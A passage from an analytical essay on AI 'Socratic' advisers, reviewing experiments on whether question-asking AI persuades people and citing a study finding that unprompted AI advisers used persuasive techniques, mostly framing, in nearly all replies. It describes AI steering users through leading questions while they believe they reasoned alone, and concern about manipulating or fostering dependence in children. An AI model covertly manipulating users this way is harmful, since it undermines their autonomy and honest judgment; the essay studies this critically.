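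Asking users whether they had thought for themselves would not be enough either. In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, people who were given plausible reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but they did not clearly change their answers more than people who were given none. Someone who has spent ten minutes answering questions will probably feel even more strongly that she reasoned her way to the conclusion.

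The risk may be greater for children, who have fewer settled beliefs against which to test a leading question. An interviewee in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People* worries that such systems could manipulate people or make them dependent, and would be more protective of children because they are still developing.

### Do questions persuade?

Lara and Deckers want their adviser to be persuasive. They expect it to influence people more than a human partner would, because people will trust its reasoning and take pride in a decision they made themselves. They write that resisting the force of reason "will be much more difficult". This influence is welcome if the AI has reasoned well, but if it has not, a user who is proud of her conclusion may be slow to look for the mistake.

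So far, however, AI systems have persuaded people more by giving them facts than by drawing out their views. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader first asks about the other person's views and experiences. Deep canvassing was significantly less persuasive than simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible, which fits what Argyle and colleagues found.

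Asking questions did not clearly help human persuaders either. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. This is weaker evidence, because the persuaders chose their own approach and the figure combines three approaches. Some may have turned to open questions only when facts were not working.

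These results are somewhat reassuring about open questions, which let people raise whatever matters to them. They are less informative about the questions Ruth's advisers asked, most of which called for a yes or no and built on the previous answer. A deep canvasser would want to hear Ruth's story about her father, but her first adviser drew a conclusion after only two short answers.

An adviser may also influence people without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations in which AI models played both the user and the adviser. When the adviser had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of its 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique. About a third used framing, which means presenting information in a way that favours one view of it. Prompting users to reflect was also among the most common techniques.

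The researchers counted appeals to logic as persuasion, and it is hard to give useful advice without any, so the near-perfect score is less alarming than it sounds. Finding a technique in a reply also does not show that the technique would change a real person's mind. But the amount of framing is a reason to doubt that a model will ask neutral questions just because nobody has told it to take a side.

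An adviser that asks questions can still supply facts. Lara and Deckers want theirs to correct factual mistakes, and it could easily do so with a question. Ruth would learn as much from "Did you know that your father failed his last eye test?" as from the plain statement. If people are persuaded mainly by the number of claims they hear, as the experiments on short and slow messages suggest, an adviser that filled its questions with facts might be as persuasive as one that made speeches. Ruth would probably also be more inclined to think she had reached the conclusion on her own after questions than after a speech.
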